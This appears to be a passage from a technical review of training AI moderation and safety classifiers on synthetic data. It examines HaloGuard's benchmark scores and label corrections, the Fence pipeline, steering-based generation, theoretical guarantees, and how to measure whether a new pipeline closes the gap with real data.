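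These lists guide the writing of paired counterfactuals, pairs of examples that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, and so in label. A request for the best accelerant to burn down a shop could be paired with a question about how investigators detect accelerants. The word "accelerant" then appears in both classes and no longer predicts the label. The pipeline also uses the same role-play framings and encodings for harmful and harmless prompts, unlike the prompt-injection test, where four of the five wrappers appeared only around attacks. In the final data, 35% of records are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a policy's boundary, and 17% are ordinary harmless messages.

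Pairing could teach classifiers to treat a scholarly tone as a sign of harmlessness, because the harmless request in each pair takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history or journalism. The developers partly counter this by adding false research pretexts to some harmful requests.

The generator imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of an existing prompt when it writes a pair, to make the prompts sound real. Generated text is usually longer than requested, so the developers adjust the requested lengths to compensate. But some of the prompts it imitates are also synthetic. WildGuard is the largest source, with 49,550 records, and a model wrote most of that dataset. ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain real users' messages, supply about 7% of the source records, although the pipeline samples the sources more evenly than these counts suggest.

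The data covers 46 languages. In an early version, the developers translated only harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers now translate both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair, but report that this only partly fixes the problem.

### HaloGuard's scores

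The table gives F1 scores for the two HaloGuard models (0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters) and for the best of the other guards in the developers' comparison. The last column shows whether the training data drew on the same source as the benchmark.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | Best other guard | Same source in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
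| OpenAI moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 | None listed |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 | Yes |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 | Yes |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 | None listed |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | None listed |

The two HaloGuard models' headline averages are 90.9 and 92.0 (92.1 in the detailed results). Both models did worst on ToxicChat, the set of prompts from real chatbot users. Their lead there also depends on the developers' choice to compare them with Qwen3Guard's strict mode. In loose mode, the largest Qwen3Guard model comes within 2 points of both HaloGuard models.

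Four of the seven benchmarks come from sources seen in training. Of the other three, HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, and nearly every guard scores 98 or more on SimpleSafetyTests. OpenAI's moderation set is therefore the most informative. The two models beat the best other guard on it by 2.7 and 6.4 points, which is modest evidence that the improvement carries over to new sources.

The smaller model's false positive rate averages 4.3% over the seven benchmarks, but it was 22.1% on English prompts in a multilingual evaluation. The developers describe that evaluation as internal, but its overall F1 matches the model's score on PolyGuardPrompts, a public test in 17 languages, and the results for each language group produce the reported averages when weighted by the languages in PolyGuardPrompts. The two are probably the same test. The developers also write that PolyGuardPrompts shares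 no English source with their data, although it consists largely of translated WildGuard text. The model's English F1 there was 87.1, about 9 points below its score on WildGuardTest. A different threshold could explain this, but the technical report doesn't give the threshold.

The threshold is unclear elsewhere too. The technical report describes a separate threshold for each label, but according to the model card, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the published scores come from a single tuned threshold of 0.65. In the card for the larger model, *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, Astroware acknowledges that the technical report gives two false positive rates for that model, 3.5% and 4.7%.

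The developers report no ablation, an experiment that retrains the model with one component removed, so readers can't tell whether the pairs, the imitation of style or the detailed policy produced the gains. They also report no score on their own test split of 10,451 records, which kept each prompt together with its pair, rewordings and translations. Comparing a score on that split with the ToxicChat score would have shown how far synthetic prompts still overstate accuracy.

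### Benchmark mistakes or classifier mistakes?

HaloGuard's developers attribute most of its apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels. They reviewed 1,420 errors and classed 731 as labelling mistakes, 648 as real errors and 41 as ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3 and lowered its miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

The technical report doesn't identify the reviewers or give any measure of their agreement. The reviewers judged each case by HaloGuard's own policy, so the corrected score measures agreement with that policy. It doesn't show that the original labels were wrong under the benchmarks' policies.

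The reviewers also checked only the apparent errors. Suppose a test labels 1,000 prompts harmful and 1,000 harmless, and the model misses 95 of the harmful ones and flags 43 of the harmless ones. Relabelling 73 of the misses as harmless raises recall from 90.5% to 97.6% and leaves the false positive rate at about 4%. But if the benchmark labels some harmless prompts as harmful, the model has probably flagged some of them, and each counts as a success. If 45 of the 905 apparent successes are really harmless, the false positive rate roughly doubles to 7.9%, while recall barely changes.

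The developers call their corrected figures conservative because they left some errors unreviewed, but that follows only if the successes were labelled correctly. To find out, reviewers would need to check a random sample of all the prompts without seeing the model's verdicts.

### Making synthetic messages harder to recognise

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested a different approach on two internal applications at JPMorgan. One model writes harmful messages from a written rule and some real harmless queries. A second model receives a real message and a generated one, predicts which is which, and explains its prediction. A third uses the explanations to revise the first model's instructions, so that the next batch is harder to distinguish from real messages.

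The researchers trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on data from the full pipeline and on data from a single pass without revision. All the test messages were real and had human labels. The table gives macro-F1.

| Task | Test messages | Single pass | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections in a search tool | 467 harmless, 114 harmful | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Off-topic questions to a help chatbot | 154 on topic, 46 off topic | 0.45 | 0.66 |

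A classifier that never flags anything would score 0.44 on the off-topic test, so the single-pass version was close to useless. Judging by its macro-F1 and accuracy, it caught about 2 of the 46 off-topic questions. The full pipeline's version caught just under half of them and flagged about 15% of the on-topic ones.

A shortcut, detecting generated text instead of harm, could explain the single-pass failure. Every harmless message in the training data was real and every harmful one was synthetic, so a classifier could get perfect training scores this way. It would then flag almost nothing on a test made up entirely of real messages. Revising the generator's instructions makes the shortcut harder to learn, which may be why it helped.

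The overlap between source and label also caused a problem inside the pipeline. When Lakara and colleagues let the system revise the second model's instructions as well, the revisions gradually changed that model's task from distinguishing real from synthetic text to distinguishing safe from harmful text. The team kept those instructions fixed in the final version.

The tests are small. On prompt injections, the full pipeline raised accuracy by 3 points, or about 17 of 581 messages. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on real harmful messages, so the results show that revision helped but not how much of the gap remains.

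### Several generators

In their hate speech experiments, Zhang and colleagues improved detection by using several generators instead of one. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found that, on some general tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic data from several models could compete with ones trained on real data.

*SingGuard-NSFA* used 74 generators, but its classifiers still scored lower on data from unfamiliar sources. All four models reached an F1 of at least 94% on the developers' own synthetic tests, while the largest scored 91.3% on prompts adapted from five public datasets. The drop in performance is probably larger than the difference in F1, because a higher share of harmful prompts raises F1, and harmful prompts make up 67% of the adapted set but 46% of the synthetic prompt set. For example, a classifier with 94% recall and a 5% false positive rate would score about 94%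 on the synthetic set and 96% on the adapted one.

Which generator writes which class also matters. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a pipeline in which models with safety restrictions wrote the safe queries and unrestricted models wrote the unsafe ones. As with ExpGuard's replies, the label can then be inferred from which model wrote the text. Having every generator write both classes avoids this, although some will refuse to write harmful text.

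*More is Less* (2025), a study of chatbot training, gives further reason for caution. It found that preference data from several models worked well for general tasks but poorly for safety training. This result may not apply to classifiers, because chatbots learn to produce replies rather than label them.

A team can also get more varied text from a single generator, but methods that make its output more harmful may make it less varied. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, 2026) added a vector to a model's activations to push its replies towards faults such as toxicity or hallucination. Stronger steering reduced variety. Classifiers trained on the best steered data outperformed those trained on prompted data for three of four faults, but only 41 of the 136 settings beat prompting. The most useful settings balanced the intended fault, coherence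 and variety.

### Adding real data

Reflection AI's probe improved greatly on deployment and vendor conversations once its training data included some of them. It needed more than a handful of these examples to improve that much, though, and many teams don't have that many.

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) varied the synthetic share of a fixed-size training set. With 5,000 examples, replacing 125 synthetic ones with human-written ones reliably improved performance. Human data also helped on tests from a different distribution, so the gain didn't come only from artifacts shared by the human training and test sets. But the tasks were fact-checking and question answering, where people agree on labels more often than they do in moderation.

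A recent moderation experiment did the reverse, adding synthetic examples to real ones. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026) trained a model to sort toxic messages in game chat into six classes. Macro-F1 on the test set was 0.597 with no synthetic data and 0.623 with 5%, but between 0.465 and 0.585 at the five other proportions tried. The scores vary too erratically to show that 5% is the best proportion. The model without synthetic data ranked first on the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions.

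Cost also affects the choice between human and synthetic data. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared the two at equal budgets for training chatbots on preferences. Synthetic data did better at small budgets. At larger budgets, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarisation. A safety team would have to repeat the comparison for its own classifier, because finding a rare harmful message costs far more than asking someone to compare two replies.

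### When training on synthetic data provably works

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, derive conditions under which a classifier trained on synthetic data will also do well on real data. They assume the same labelling rule applies to both, so their guarantees don't cover a generator that follows a different policy from the operator's.

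The guarantee is strongest when the synthetic data covers everything in real traffic. Let P(x) and Q(x) be how common message x is in traffic and in the synthetic data, as before, and suppose P(x)/Q(x) is never greater than C. Excess error is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. Each kind of message is at most C times as common in traffic as in the synthetic data, so

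excess error in use ≤ C × excess error on synthetic data

If no example is more than 20 times as likely in use as in the synthetic data, an excess error of 0.5% on synthetic data can become at most 10% in use. More synthetic examples help by reducing the excess error on synthetic data. When the model can represent the right rule, the researchers' upper limit on excess error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many examples. If the ratio of the two likelihoods has no maximum but the average of its square over the synthetic data is finite, halving the limit on excess error in use takes 256 times as many.

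The guarantee fails for messages that the synthetic data never covers. If such messages make up 30% of traffic, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and still misclassify almost all of them. No score on synthetic data can rule this out, even with unlimited examples.

When the two sets don't overlap at all, the same can happen to all real traffic. The sets can look almost identical and still not overlap. If every synthetic message ended with an extra space and no real message did, the sets would share no messages. More generally, two distributions have no overlap exactly when some classifier can tell them apart perfectly, which connects the theory to the two-sample classifier test.

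Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how quickly scores can change. Suppose the classifier's score f is positive for harmful messages and negative for harmless ones, and the true log-odds of harm, f*, has the same sign as f at a synthetic message x. If f can change by at most L for each unit of distance between messages, and f* by at most L*, neither can change sign within a distance of

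r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L, |f*(x)| / L* )

With f(x) = 2, L = 4, f*(x) = 3 and L* = 10, this distance is the smaller of 2/4 and 3/10, which is 0.3. The classifier does as well as the best possible one on every real message within 0.3 of x. Its total excess error is at most the share of real messages that are not within this distance of any correctly classified synthetic message.

This condition is hard to check for safety classifiers because nobody knows f* or L*. Changing a few words can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, as HaloGuard's pairs illustrate. Near such a boundary, the safe distance is short, so a generator would need to produce many closely spaced examples there.

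The experiments support both the warning and a more hopeful view, but they use images. The researchers took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears and used four image generators to recreate them from written descriptions, producing 32,200 synthetic images. A classifier could separate the real images from the synthetic ones almost perfectly. To show that the worst case is possible, the researchers trained a network on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and as high as 99.25% on real ones.

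The researchers point out that ordinary training would almost certainly not produce such a network. When they trained 90 network designs on synthetic images alone, designs with lower error on synthetic images usually had lower error on real ones too. For one generator, the synthetic error explained 92% of the variation in the real error. This suggests synthetic tests can help rank classifiers even without overlap, but telling a cat from a bear is much less ambiguous than judging whether a request is harmful.

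### How to test an improvement

To find out whether a new pipeline closes the gap, a team should train the same model three times, on data from the old pipeline, data from the new one, and real messages. The training sets should have the same size, share of harmful messages and labelling policy. The team then tests all three on a random sample of later traffic with human labels, setting each threshold to give the same false positive rate. With recall as the measure,

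share of gap closed = (new − old) / (real − old)

If training on the old synthetic data gives 50% recall, the new synthetic data 62% and real data 80%, the new pipeline has closed 40% of the gap. HaloGuard's 90.9 can't be interpreted this way because its developers didn't train a comparable model on real data.

Some studies already use parts of this design. Deshpande and colleagues replaced the faulty replies in existing datasets with the same number of generated ones and kept the original test sets. *ToxiGAN* (2026), on generating toxic training examples, compares its method with training on only a few real examples and with an ideal case that keeps all the real examples. Neither study uses a company's own traffic. Fence tests on real messages from its applications but does not include a model trained on real harmful messages.

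The model trained on real messages has an advantage if its training and test data come from the same users and weeks. Testing all three models also on a second product's traffic would show how much of its lead depends on that overlap. The test also needs enough harmful messages. With 200, the 12-point improvement in the example has a margin of error of about 10 points if each model is tested on a separate sample. Testing all the models on the same messages usually narrows the margin.

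The team should also train a fourth version on the new synthetic data plus a few hundred real messages. A company with enough labelled real messages to run this test can probably spare that many for training.
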